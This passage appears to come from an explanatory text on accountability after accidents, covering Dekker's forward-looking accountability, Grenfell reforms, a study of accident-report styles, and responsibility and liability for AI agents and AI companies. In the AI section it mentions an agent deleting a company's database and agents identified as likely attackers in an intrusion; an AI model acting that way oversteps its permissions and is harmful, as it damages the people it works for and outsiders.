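The inquiry panel could say more about blame than most investigators can, because it questioned witnesses and read a huge number of documents. An analyst who draws an AcciMap from a published report can place "the company chose a cheaper panel" at the right level, but cannot tell an honest misjudgement from a lie. If the analyst doesn't assign blame, readers shouldn't conclude that nobody was at fault.

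### Who must repair what?

Dekker, who criticizes the concept of "human error" and disputed Reason's model, argues for forward-looking accountability. He wants people to ask after an accident who was hurt, what they need, and who is obliged to meet those needs. He would hold people to account by requiring them to explain what happened and help put it right, rather than by punishing them.

This works well for much of what the Grenfell panel recommended, including a single construction regulator, licences for contractors who work on higher-risk buildings, compulsory accreditation for fire risk assessors, and a duty on the government to publish its response to every inquiry recommendation. The last matters most for accountability because ministers would have to say publicly what they had done or why they had refused, and without such a record an organisation can promise to learn from a disaster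 and then do nothing.

Forward-looking accountability works less well for the manufacturers. Someone who falsifies a fire test does not mainly lack information or support, and may still profit from dishonesty if the worst consequence is having to help design better tests. Bereaved families may also want a court to decide whether anyone committed a crime, and a promise of reform cannot replace that. Dekker's questions therefore suit cases of honest people working in bad conditions much better than cases of fraud, and an investigator needs to find out which happened before deciding whether to use them.

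### Does the style of a report change who readers want to punish?

Heraghty, Dekker and Rae (2018), in *Accident Report Interpretation*, tested whether the way investigators write up an accident affects what readers do about it. The accident happened on a British construction site, where a worker knocked a 3.8-kilogram tool off a bolt. It fell 16 metres and landed about three metres from another crew, but hurt nobody. The workers had brought tool lanyards but left them in a bag.

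The researchers gave 93 construction company staff one of three reports, chosen at random, and asked each of them for three corrective actions.

| Report | How it described the accident | Actions aimed at the people involved | Actions that punished someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | One story, with a focus on what the workers did wrong | 27 of 98 (28%) | 4 |
| Systems | Strengths and weaknesses of five parts of the job, such as the tools and the briefing | 8 of 100 (8%) | 0 |
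| Multiple stories | Each person's own account, word for word | 5 of 97 (5%) | 0 |

One reader of the linear report wanted the "immediate dismissal" of the crew. Most of the other actions aimed at people were milder, such as retraining.

The overall difference is large, but the style of the report may not be the cause. The second and third reports contained facts that the first left out, as the researchers acknowledge, so readers may have responded to those facts rather than the wording. A better test would give all readers the same facts and vary only the order and style. The result on punishment is also weaker than it looks. If four different readers proposed the four punishments, the probability that all four had the linear report by chance is about 1 in 90, but it rises to about 1 in 9 if two readers proposed two each.

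The most important limitation for accountability is that the researchers sorted actions into those about the people involved and those about the system, with no category for holding a manager to account. The experiment therefore can't show how often readers shifted responsibility to managers and how often they assigned it to no one. A few readers did look to management. One reader of the multiple-stories report wanted managers to reconsider cost limits that affected safety, since the company had refused to buy a more suitable wrench.

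### Who answers for an AI agent?

The problem of many hands is worse when some of the contributors are software agents. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that no single person controls every step that leads to an AI agent's action, and that agents act too quickly for people to intervene. They think the word "autonomous" makes this worse. Engineers use it for a system that works without step-by-step instructions, while philosophers use it for a being that can choose its own principles and answer for them. When a company attributes a failure to its system's "autonomous behaviour", it implies the second meaning and draws attention away from its own staff.

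They write that such a failure is "everyone's and no one's", but their own example suggests that some responsibility can be traced to particular people. If an agent deletes a company's database, somebody gave it permission to delete things, and somebody else approved its use. An investigator may not be able to explain why the agent deleted the database, but can usually find out who gave it permission.

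Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply Vaughan's idea to the companies that build AI. They describe four ways in which organisations drift towards disaster, drawn from research on earlier accidents, and look for each in AI companies:

- *Production pressure.* Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle, so people who urge caution have to prove that a release is dangerous.
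- *False assurance from past success.* Each release without a catastrophe makes the next one easier to approve.
- *Structural secrecy.* Because companies divide up the work, a safety team's warning may never reach the people who decide.
- *Weak independent oversight.* Companies largely write, apply and enforce their own safety policies.

The process "does not require villains", they write, and more rules or accountability mechanisms are unlikely to be enough on their own, because people who follow every rule can still drift. They concede that the same evidence would fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. They suggest telling the two apart by checking whether companies revise their safety policies in response to new safety information or to their competitors' moves. Until someone does this, their argument is a reason to look for drift but doesn't show that it has happened.

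Several of their remedies would strengthen accountability. They want companies to answer safety objections in writing and pass them on through a channel separate from the managers under pressure to release a product. At NASA, such a channel could have taken the Thiokol engineers' objections past the middle managers. Written answers would also reduce the problem of many hands, since whoever rejected an objection would have to sign the reasons.

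Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientists who wrote AI as Normal Technology, argue that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that policymakers should make this clear. They also want standards for how the companies govern themselves. They do not think settling who is responsible would by itself show how to prevent the next incident.

Liability for outcomes avoids part of Barkett and colleagues' objection to rules, because a company cannot escape it by completing the right forms. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $200,000 a year, and cuts the yearly chance that its agents do $10 million of damage to outsiders from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. It prevents an average of

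(0.05 − 0.01) × $10 million = $400,000

of damage a year. A company that has to pay for all the damage will save money by buying the safeguard. But if victims must prove that a particular employee was careless, and manage it in only 40 per cent of cases, the company saves just $160,000 and is better off without the safeguard. A law that made the company liable without this proof would restore the incentive, provided the company could afford to pay and the victim could find out whose agents did the damage. After the Hugging Face intrusion, it was OpenAI that identified its own agents as the likely attackers.

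Liability could also make companies more secretive. Barkett and colleagues want AI companies to have an anonymous, no-fault system for reporting incidents, like the one in American aviation. People will report less if their reports can become evidence against them. Aviation partly solves this by keeping the NTSB's reports out of damages suits while letting courts establish fault from other evidence. An AI company could similarly pay for the harm its agents cause and still protect an employee who reports a missed warning, as long as the protection doesn't cover someone who falsifies a test.
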